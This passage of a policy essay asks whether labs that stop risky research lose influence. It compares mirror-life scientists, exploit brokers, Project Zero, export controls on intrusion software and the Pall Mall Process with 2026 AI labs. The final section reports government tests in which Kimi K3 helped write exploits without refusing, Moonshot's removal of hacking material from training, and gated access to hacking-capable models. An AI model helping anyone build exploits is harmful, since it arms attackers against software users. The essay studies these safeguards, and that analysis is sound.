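| Several US funders | Refused to pay for research aimed at mirror life, or said that the synthetic biology they fund should avoid enabling it | Researchers who take their money |
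| UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, October 2025 | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse | Researchers it funds, who face extra care but no ban |
| WHO, February 2026 | Explained how its existing guidance on risky research could apply | Nobody |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, by March 2026 | Asked for agreed red lines and a global forum | Nobody |

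Only the funders' policies have any force, and anyone with other funding can ignore them. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium. He thought it should be uncontroversial to rule out research that leads directly to mirror life.

The American funding ban of July 2026 is broad enough that it might cover mirror bacteria, but it came out of the dispute over viruses, so the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria can't take credit for it.

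Governments were still at an early stage that autumn. In November the American research institute RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), which explains the basic science to officials who might be new to the idea. Matthew Nicotra, who co-wrote the guide, had signed the warning. The National University of Singapore had also planned an international meeting for the autumn.

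Still, a norm has changed. Five years before the warning, a scientist could win public money to build mirror cells. A year after it, several funders had ruled out such proposals, and the older projects in the United States, Europe and China had shrunk or ended. This probably wouldn't have happened so soon without the 38 authors, so they had influence in the strict sense. The norm is largely untested, since nobody is known to want to break it.

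### Did giving up the goal make the authors more credible?

In 1992 Brewster and Laskowski made the central point about immunity, but they had no mirror-cell project to give up, and funders later paid for work on mirror cells anyway. In 2024 people who had wanted to build mirror cells made the same point, and funders changed their policies. The comparison suggests that giving up their plans may have helped them persuade funders.

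The source of the warning might matter because scientists who hoped to build mirror cells had a strong incentive to find flaws in the case against them. Their eventual acceptance of that case is some evidence for it. It would also be hard to accuse them of fearing a technology they didn't understand. The two signers who wrote in Think Global Health evidently thought the change of mind would impress readers, because they opened their article with it.

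But the two warnings differed in many other ways. The 1992 letter was short, had two authors, and appeared when the technology was much further off. The 2024 group included two Nobel laureates and sixteen members of national academies, and it produced a book-length technical report. Most of its members were immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and others who had never tried to make a mirror cell and were known for other work.

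WHO's guidance closely follows the authors' analysis, quotes their conclusion and introduces them as "38 leading scientists", but it doesn't mention that any of them had once wanted to build mirror life. This is limited evidence, but their standing and analysis seem to have been enough, at least for WHO. No funder appears to have said that the scientists' change of mind persuaded it, either.

Money may also explain the campaign's influence. Public funders paid for the early science, while philanthropies and networks linked to longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously, have been associated with the recent alarm, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). GESDA is a Swiss foundation that tries to prepare diplomats for new technologies. A warning backed by staff, a travel budget and a series of conferences will have more influence than a letter to a journal,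 whoever signs it.

But the funding drew attention more reliably than it produced agreement. At the workshop sponsored by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, one speaker thought a mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins in cells, might be a red line. Another thought it premature to identify measures for reducing the risk. Several speakers wanted much better evidence on how immune systems and ecosystems would respond.

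The weakest part of the credibility argument is that Adamala and her colleagues lost little by stopping (*P* in the earlier formula was small). The project they gave up was at least a decade from working and would probably have needed a hundred times the money they had. A scientist who cared only about applause could have made the same choice, so stopping was weak evidence of sincerity.

Glass, George Church and Craig Venter, who had spent decades on synthetic life, arguably took a bigger risk, because a public scare about artificial organisms might have led to restrictions on their whole field. But they and their co-authors reduced that risk by defending synthetic-cell research in the warning.

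The authors' prior standing and the quality of the analysis probably explain most of the response, and the money explains much of its speed. The former enthusiasts probably added some credibility with fellow scientists, who were the most likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction.

### Abandoning a goal and abandoning a skill

None of the former grant holders had to stop doing research. The most likely route to a mirror bacterium combines building synthetic cells with making mirror molecules, and Adamala continued to work on synthetic cells. She therefore still has contributory expertise in about half of what she would need to judge a new proposal, and she can stay in touch with the people who make mirror molecules.

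Her continuing work also brought her an appointment to a National Academies committee on the safety of synthetic cells. Her committee biography, in *External Review of Environmental, Biosafety, and Biosecurity Considerations for Synthetic Cell Research*, mentions her laboratory's research and an international consortium of synthetic-cell engineers that she co-founded. In April 2026 the committee briefed Congress on its findings, published as *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026).

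The committee concluded that synthetic cells do not generally bring fundamentally new categories of risk. It treated mirror biochemistry as a related subject that falls outside its definition of a synthetic cell. As a committee member, Adamala therefore has a say mainly over the research she still does.

The case is only weak evidence against the warning that labs lose influence by stopping, because the relevant research never ended. It would have been much stronger evidence if Adamala had closed her laboratory in 2023 and still got onto the committee in 2026. The case does show that a scientist can renounce a dangerous aim and keep the knowledge needed to help police it, provided that the same knowledge has safer uses.

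However, keeping the skill also carries a risk. Adamala and colleagues acknowledged that once someone can build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, and can make mirror versions of those parts, the same method would produce a mirror bacterium. Progress in ordinary synthetic cells therefore brings mirror life closer, whatever the scientists intend. They judged synthetic-cell research valuable enough to continue, and they may well be right, but they also had careers in it.

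Devaraj and Isaacs have used their knowledge to argue about the details. With their three co-authors they called the warning "strong but incomplete", because it left unclear which preparatory research should be allowed. They compared the path from ordinary biochemistry to mirror bacteria to a slippery slope, and looked for places where scientists could stop and reassess the risks. They suggested five:

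- making an ordinary ribosome from scratch
- making a mirror ribosome
- enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall
- making a mirror cell that cannot reproduce even in the laboratory
- making a mirror cell that can reproduce only under tightly controlled conditions

They thought that, for now, the mirror ribosome was a strong candidate for the step to prohibit. A cell needs a ribosome to make its proteins, and everyone would know whether a laboratory had built a mirror one. Stopping at the ordinary ribosome would block useful research unrelated to mirror life, while stopping at the membrane would leave very little work to do before someone could make a mirror cell.

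Others took up this approach at the National Academies workshop that September. Speakers discussed the risks in terms of the same slope, and James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund wanted clear technical milestones at which research would pause. Devaraj gave closing reflections. Two scientists from the universities that had received money to build mirror cells thus helped shape how others discuss limiting such cells.

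*A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that the stopping points in their scheme can guide legitimate researchers but don't restrain someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. On this view, the rules also have to keep the necessary materials and methods out of reach.

### Ting Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, the best-known critic of the warning, did not sign it and still works on mirror molecules. His laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, has made mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and transcribe it into RNA. In 2023 he hoped to assemble such parts into cell-like entities that could replicate and metabolise (Ball, 2023, *Mirror-Image Life*).

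Zhu (2025), writing in *Nature*, agreed that nobody should make organisms that could endanger health or the environment, but objected that scientists were moving too quickly to hard limits on basic research. His group had needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It had been working on a highly simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and was still years from finishing. Even a finished ribosome would make only short peptides and small proteins. A living cell needs hundreds or thousands of kinds of component, many not yet characterised, and they all have to fold and fit together correctly.

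Zhu compared early restrictions to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity. He thought a mirror ribosome would probably make drug discovery much faster, because it could produce mirror peptides in large numbers. He proposed waiting to impose restrictions until someone assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from natural parts. He argued that a mirror cell would be so much harder to make that governments would still have time to act after that, and they would know more.

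Part of the reply is that the authors had explicitly exempted mirror molecules. They did so in the *Science* article, but Zhu still had some reason to worry. In their April 2025 slides, the authors wanted funders to reject both attempts to create mirror life and work to establish "key enabling technologies", which could easily include his ribosome. WHO has since noted that some scientists think nobody should make mirror ribosomes. Fady is somewhat less strict. He would rather nobody made them, but he could accept their use in manufacturing drugs if nobody ever put one into a cell.

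The reply to his checkpoint is stronger. McCarty and Moorhouse argue that the hardest part of making mirror life is making artificial life at all. If so, scientists would reach Zhu's checkpoint only after solving most of the problem. Governments can also take many years to act on an obvious risk. Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the United Nations University's policy research centre, gave climate change as an example at the GESDA event. The disagreement therefore depends on how long it would take to get from an ordinary synthetic cell to a mirror one, and nobody has a good estimate. Given how bad the worst outcome would be, it seems wiser to have the rules ready before scientists reach the checkpoint than to start writing them then.

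Zhu has a laboratory and a research programme to protect, and he declared competing interests. The scientists who issued the warning also had an interest, since a limit on mirror genomes and proteins would burden laboratories like his more than their own. Zhu also knows more than almost anyone about how hard it is to build a mirror ribosome, so a committee that wanted to regulate one should consult him.

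So far, staying in the research has not obviously given Zhu more influence than Adamala and her colleagues have had. Funders adopted the limit on mirror organisms that her group requested, and the warning had already exempted mirror molecules when he objected. He is working with more than a dozen other researchers on voluntary ethical boundaries, which may become influential.

Zhu's position would be much stronger if scientists tried to rule out building mirror ribosomes. Adamala can promise never to build one, but she would give up little by doing so. Zhu was still trying to build one in September 2025, and a promise from him would stop the work at one of the few laboratories that might succeed.

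## Exploit sellers, bug hunters and the rules on hacking tools

Adamala could stop working on mirror cells and keep her skills, because those skills also had safer uses. But in computer security, safe and dangerous work are often the same, and the difference is whom the researcher tells about it afterwards.

Every large program contains vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider do something the owner did not permit. Developers miss many of their own, so they rely on other people to look for them. To show that a flaw is real and serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw. The software's maker can then fix the flaw and test the fix against the exploit, but a spy or a thief could use the same exploit to break in. The most valuable exploits are for zero-days, flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

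From 2011, Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, reported dozens of flaws, mostly in parts of web browsers, to two American programmes that pay researchers and pass the details to the software's maker. In October 2013 he offered exploits to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. His public reports dropped steeply towards the end of that year. Tsyrklevich (2015), who studied Hacking Team's leaked emails, thought the drop might mark when Toropov began selling in secret.

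### Netragard closes its exploit brokerage

Toropov also seems to have sold exploits through Netragard, an American company that mainly tested clients' defences by attacking them. Netragard also bought exploits from researchers and resold them, normally only to customers in the United States. In July 2015 hackers published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed that Netragard had sold Hacking Team an exploit and that Hacking Team's customers included Egypt and Ethiopia. Hacking Team's officials had denied dealing with such governments.

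Netragard's chief executive, Adriel Desautels, said it had made only one such sale, as an exception. On 9 July he announced that he had cut ties with Hacking Team and tightened the vetting of customers. Less than two weeks later he closed the brokerage. He wrote that the leak had proved that Netragard could not sufficiently check the ethics and intentions of new buyers (quoted in Threatpost).

Desautels added that Netragard would probably reopen the programme if governments regulated the market correctly. That condition technically made the closure a pause, but in practice it was close to an exit, because governments might never regulate the market to Netragard's satisfaction.

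He wanted rules to hold buyers accountable for how they used exploits, as he thought American law did with gun owners, rather than restrict zero-days themselves. He cited the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls as the wrong model. His remarks appeared on the last day for public comments on an American draft of the Wassenaar rules, which left little time to influence it.

It's hard to find any trace of Desautels's proposal in the rules that followed. The US government did drop its draft, but much larger companies were also demanding that. There is also no evidence that Netragard influenced any rule while it sold exploits, so it probably had little influence to lose. It probably kept its expertise, since its business still involved breaking into systems.

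Others quickly filled the gap. In the same week, the French exploit seller VUPEN launched Zerodium, a company that buys zero-days, according to Threatpost's *VUPEN Launches New Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Zerodium* (2015). By September Zerodium was publicly offering a million dollars for a way to break into an iPhone remotely. Hacking Team had never depended on Netragard. Schneier's *Hacking Team's Purchasing of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2015) quotes an analysis that lists three other suppliers the company contacted in 2013 and a fourth it began working with closely in 2014.

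So Netragard's exit did little to reduce the supply of exploits, but that is a different failure from losing influence over the rules.

### Project Zero and its deadline

In July 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Unlike exploit sellers, the team doesn't sell what it finds. It sends the details to the software's maker and publishes them after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw.

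Before that, Google's researchers had let makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team argues that delay is dangerous because attackers often find the same flaws independently. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team cuts the deadline to seven days.

Software makers objected almost at once. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Chris Betz of Microsoft's security team wrote that the decision felt less like principle than a "gotcha" that might hurt customers (eWeek, *Microsoft Blasts Google's Handling of Windows 8.1 Flaw Disclosure*). Less than two weeks later, Project Zero also published unfixed flaws in Apple's products (Lemos, 2015, *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher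 Tensions*).

Google has changed the policy several times since, mostly in response to problems like these:

| Date | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if the maker commits to a fix within that time | Makers that release fixes on a set day each month |
| 2020 | Details stay private for the full 90 days by default, even if the fix comes early | Incomplete fixes, and users who were slow to install them |
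| 2021 | If the maker meets the deadline, details appear 30 days after the fix | Complaints that users still had too little time to install fixes |
| July 2025 | Within about a week of a report, Google names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details | Fixes that take a long time to reach users' devices |

The first change looks like a direct response to Microsoft, since Google's explanation gives the example of a monthly update due two days after the deadline. ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures* describes the 2020 change, and Anderson's *Google Project Zero Adds 30-Day Grace Period to Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports the complaints behind the 2021 change.

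By July 2025 the team had set the 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, and 95 of them had become public without a fix. Google counts the other 95.5 per cent as fixed in time. Since February 2015 the figure is 96.9 per cent, but this includes fixes made during the 14-day extension. Makers fixed about 85 per cent of the flaws in that period (1,629 of 1,927) within the original 90 days, compared with about 83 per cent in the months before the extension existed. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the extra two weeks. The larger gain probably came at the start, when makers went from having no deadline to having one.

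Google has also given longer extensions in ten cases. The longest was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors.

The 2025 change deals with a delay that the earlier figures leave out. A chip maker may fix its own code quickly, but a phone is safe only after its maker has built the fix into an update and the owner has installed it. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, hoped that early public notice would prompt companies further down the supply chain to ask about fixes. He conceded that it would also bring unwelcome attention to makers that have no such companies downstream. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

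The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed as fixed 57 flaws reported that year, 54 of them within 90 days. For 46 of the 57, the team didn't know when the fix first reached a user's device, so it still couldn't measure the delay it most wanted to shorten. Six flaws were past the deadline, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. That is embarrassing for Google, but it suggests the team holds its employer to the same rule.

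The volunteers who develop FFmpeg, free video software that many companies build into their products, have a different complaint. In 2025 Google's AI bug-finder, Big Sleep, reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for playing video from a 1995 computer game. The developers asked why a company worth trillions should report flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes, according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. In *fuzzer and security issues*, one developer, Michael (2025), partly blamed the delay to a new version on the stream of security reports from Google and elsewhere. Project Zero says its researchers often suggest fixes, but a deadline designed to pressure Microsoft is much harder on unpaid developers.

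Publishing an unfixed flaw may also help attackers. Google replies that a typical report covers only one part of an attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. This is plausible, but Google is judging the effects of its own policy.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, had used a 45-day deadline since 2000, before Project Zero adopted its own. Google says one maker responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and that Project Zero's policy led another to release security updates twice as often. It also admits that some makers now deal with Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from slower responses to other researchers' reports.

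Project Zero's disclosure deadline is some of the best evidence so far that labs lose influence when they stop risky research. The deadline puts pressure on vendors only if the team has a flaw to publish. If Project Zero stopped looking for flaws, vendors could ignore its policy at once, however much its staff still knew.

### The 2013 export control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to the technologies they control. The term roughly means software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions. Proponents wanted to restrict products like FinFisher, spyware sold to governments.

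They controlled the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical information. They did not control intrusion software itself, presumably so that a traveller with an infected phone would not need an export licence.

The second control caused the most trouble. A researcher who tells a foreign company how someone could exploit its product is also giving it information about developing intrusion software, so on a literal reading the researcher might need a licence before reporting the flaw. The wording could also have hindered people who shut down botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and share the botnets' control software to do so (Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017)). An analysis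 in Just Security concluded that the new language did not clearly do what its proponents had intended.

The control did affect at least one company of the kind it targeted. According to another article in Just Security, VUPEN announced that it would sell exploits only to approved agencies in approved countries.

European countries put the rules into force first. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, and the response was overwhelmingly hostile. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies complained that the definition covered legitimate products that modify how a system's code runs, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Critics also worried about the tools that companies use to test their own defences and about antivirus programs that update themselves. The department published 32 answers to common questions, which prompted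 more complaints (Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018)). In 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to renegotiate them.

These companies also wanted to sell their products abroad without paperwork, so their opposition alone doesn't show that the rule was bad. But independent researchers with nothing to export made much the same objections. Hoffman wrote in a security trade magazine that few issues had so united researchers, companies and lawmakers.

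### Rewriting the control with researchers in the room

The American delegation that returned to Wassenaar included Katie Moussouris, according to Pindrop. She had created Microsoft's first programme for paying outsiders who reported flaws, and now ran Luta Security, which advises organisations on handling such reports. She warned that the 2013 wording would stop defenders from sharing information they needed to analyse flaws and malware (The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*).

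The members, by then 42 with India, agreed to three main changes in December 2017:

| | Wording from 2013 | Wording from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software | Items for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | Items for the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | No exception for defenders | Does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" |
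| Updates | No exception | Exempts software that only provides updates authorised by the system's owner or administrator, as long as the result is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool |

The first change matters because defenders also use tools that communicate with malicious software in order to study it, whereas "command and control" usually describes what an attacker does. In the second, vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Under these definitions, a researcher can explain a flaw to a foreign software maker without a licence. Explaining it to Hacking Team would not qualify, because Hacking Team did not intend to get it fixed.

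The exemption therefore covers repair work but not the spyware trade. Although weaker than the rule it replaced, it looks like a better safety rule. Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, welcomed the exemption in CyberScoop.

The United States finally adopted the revised control in October 2021. Its version restricts exports for malicious purposes and to certain countries and governments, but broadly allows ordinary security work (Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*). Because it depends on who receives a tool and why, it is a little closer to what Desautels wanted, though there's no sign that he influenced it.

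It is harder to judge how much credit Moussouris deserves. Pritzker had already promised to seek changes, so the United States would probably have asked for some exemption without her. The fullest account of the negotiation is her own opinion piece in The Hill, which describes the new wording as the work of a team. But the work required someone who knew which everyday exchanges the old text would block, and the diplomats who wrote that text in 2013 evidently hadn't known this.

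The episode strongly supports consulting practitioners, but it is much weaker evidence that a company must keep doing dangerous work to be consulted. Moussouris had a place because the government put her on its delegation, and she mainly contributed her experience of getting flaws reported and fixed, which did not require selling exploits. A broker that had closed its exploit business could have offered similar knowledge if officials had invited it.

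### The Pall Mall Process

Export controls don't govern how a country's own police or spies use hacking tools. According to British intelligence, about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools and services (Panagiotopoulos 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*). In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of negotiations on "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which covers spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. Governments, companies, academics, security researchers and human rights groups take part.

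Their first product was a code for governments, agreed at a Paris conference in April 2025. It is voluntary, and 27 countries have signed it. In UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), the main commitments are to:

- consider the risk of repression and human rights abuses when licensing exports, and license them only for a specific user and a lawful purpose
- use the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security or investigating serious crime
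- have a judge or another independent authority review the government's own use
- look into barring irresponsible suppliers from government contracts
- help people whom someone has wrongly targeted
- discourage former government hackers from misusing their skills
- set out what counts as legitimate security research, and look for ways to protect researchers from intimidating lawsuits

The last item suggests that governments had learned something from the Wassenaar dispute. Like Desautels's request ten years earlier, the code as a whole concerns what buyers do with the tools, but again there's no evidence that he influenced it. The spyware scandals of the intervening years were a stronger argument for it than any a small broker could have made.

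The second product, guidelines for companies, followed on 11 November 2026. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the text, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines ask companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools to vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and monitor and report abuse. They also say companies should stop sales and support where there is a credible risk of serious misuse, and should "consider" remedies for victims. The guidelines carry no penalties, and any pressure to comply is supposed to come from governments, which buy these tools and license their export.

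The companies that cause the most concern have largely stayed away. Big technology and security firms attended the launch in 2024, but none of the businesses whose products had been linked to abuses did. The Record pointed out that later participants such as NCC Group, YesWeHack and Thales don't sell the kind of services that governments use to pursue dissidents abroad. Britain and France opened an industry consultation in December 2025 that included exploit developers (techUK, 2025), but it was private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of the notorious vendors replied. Israel, home of the Pegasus spyware maker NSO Group, was not among the 25 supporters listed in the states' code in April 2025.

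Middlemen are another weak spot. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) describes brokers and resellers as essential to the trade and their secrecy as a gap in current policy. The new guidelines apply to businesses that sell these tools, but it's hard to hold unidentified brokers to a voluntary standard.

Human rights groups, which build no hacking tools, seem to have had some effect on the Pall Mall Process guidelines. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said the negotiations had moved the text from a heavy focus on national security towards a better balance with human rights. But the groups didn't get everything they wanted. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said campaigners had asked for compulsory "kill switches", more openness and stricter checks on customers (Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools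 unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

So selling hacking tools has not given companies a say in this process. The vendors' absence probably hurts the rules more than it hurts the vendors, because vendors can ignore guidelines they didn't help write and nobody enforces. According to Pytlak, countries don't even have a common way to report what they have done under either text.

The governments now ask every seller to vet customers, which may also be harder than it sounds. Desautels closed his brokerage partly because he could not do it reliably.

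## AI companies that limit or restrict hacking skills, 2026

AI companies have as much trouble vetting customers as Desautels did, and they have far more customers. Their models can now find security flaws and write exploits for whoever uses them. In 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese lab, responded by training a model to be worse at hacking than it could have been. Anthropic and OpenAI built models that were very good at hacking and chose who could use them.

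### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

Moonshot's Kimi models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run or alter them. Moonshot can't vet these users or take the models back. Earlier in the year, the British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped write exploits and carry out attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was far behind the leading American models at this work, so its lack of refusals was less dangerous than it might have been.

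Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and was much more capable. Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the details). It also trained a version without the cuts for comparison. These are the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

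| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over K3.

Two things probably explain why so much skill remained. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later stages of training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the model probably kept what the base had already learned about security. Writing an exploit also takes much the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent, and it would be hard to train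 a model that programs this well but can't attack software.

The cuts worked by Moonshot's own standard, making K3.1 Pro slightly worse at exploiting flaws than DeepSeek's model, when it would otherwise have been better. The practical benefit was small because an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead.

Moonshot's decision was closer to a partial refusal than to an exit, and the company lost little by it. Its coding scores stayed near the top, and its staff kept their expertise because they had built and measured the more dangerous version themselves.

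The decision has not brought Moonshot any visible influence so far. It got some press coverage, including Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), but there is no public sign that another lab has copied it, that a government has cited it in a policy, or that anyone has offered Moonshot a role in setting norms. Moonshot was also not the first Chinese lab to take precautions. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

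Moonshot also had a poor reputation in Washington. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, so American officials were unlikely to give it much credit for restraint.

Its most useful contribution may be the pair of scores, which let other labs see roughly how little this method achieves. Maier thought it unusual for a company to describe so frankly, in a launch announcement, how it had measured and reduced a dangerous skill.

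### Anthropic and OpenAI choose the users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and offered it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic chose the members and promised up to $100 million of free use.

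OpenAI had started its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. Individuals could apply by proving their identity, and companies could apply for their security teams. In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests about security, for applicants who passed further checks. It planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams, many more defenders than Anthropic had let in. OpenAI still wrote the criteria and judged the applications.

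Both companies were setting a safety norm about who gets to use a powerful hacking tool first. They could do this without a law or a committee because they owned the tool. A company that had refused to build such a model would have had no access to grant. This influence lasts only until someone else offers a comparable model to everyone. The open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were still behind the best closed ones in October, though they could already exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's test.

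The companies don't completely control access to their models. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He also reports that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

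### Weaknesses in encryption

Encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for computers to solve in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used methods, depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. A big enough quantum computer could factor them, though nobody has built one. Governments are therefore gradually replacing such methods with "post-quantum" ones, which use different mathematics.

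AI companies announced two sets of findings about encryption within a week, and many people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on structured lattices, a kind of many-dimensional grid that some of the new post-quantum methods rely on. The attack they describe would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic showed the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them.

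The other findings, which are still secret, concern encryption that people use today. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind it. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only make them less secure (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

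In private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics, VandeHei writes. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

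According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to halt cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. On 8 December the NSA disputed such reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

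The government revealed on 2 December that the findings existed. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. In its guidance, it listed several older methods to find and remove, but did not say that anyone had broken them. British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move (Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

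Few people knew how worried to be, and some speculated online that banks were days from disaster. On 5 December the two companies tried to calm people with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They confirmed the discoveries and said they had restricted access to them and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption, and would move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, several years early.

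The companies did not announce a pause. They defended their research as normal practice in cryptography, where people trust a method because it has survived repeated attempts to break it.

### How a finding gets a lab a hearing

The episode suggests how doing dangerous research can give a lab influence:

1. A lab learns something about a danger that officials don't know and can't quickly find out for themselves.
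2. Officials need the details to judge how serious the danger is and what to tell the public.
3. They have to ask the lab, which can then tell them what it thinks they should do.

The official statements fit this account. The agencies wrote that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies described "close consultation on what to disclose and when", and both groups coordinated what they published on 5 December (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*).

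The findings also seem to have changed a safety norm. In June, perhaps before the government heard about them, President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum methods by 2030 or 2031, depending on the method's purpose, and to finish the rest by 2035. But VandeHei reports that the companies' disclosures prompted the NSA to issue its warning, sooner than even the companies expected. Without those disclosures, the call to speed up would probably not have come that December.

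A lab that had given up this research would have had nothing to disclose, so this episode, along with Project Zero's deadlines, is some of the better evidence for the warning that labs that stop risky research lose influence over safety rules.

However, the government already agreed with the companies on the point they won, and it reportedly asked them to stop the research. The discovery that led the government to listen to them also prompted this request, because it gave China something to steal that a lab that had never done the research would not have had.

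If the companies had accepted the reported terms, they would have lost some freedom to choose what to study and publish, but it is not clear that they would have lost influence. A small team working closely with the NSA would have kept its skills and had better access to officials than almost anyone outside government.

### Would a pause have helped?

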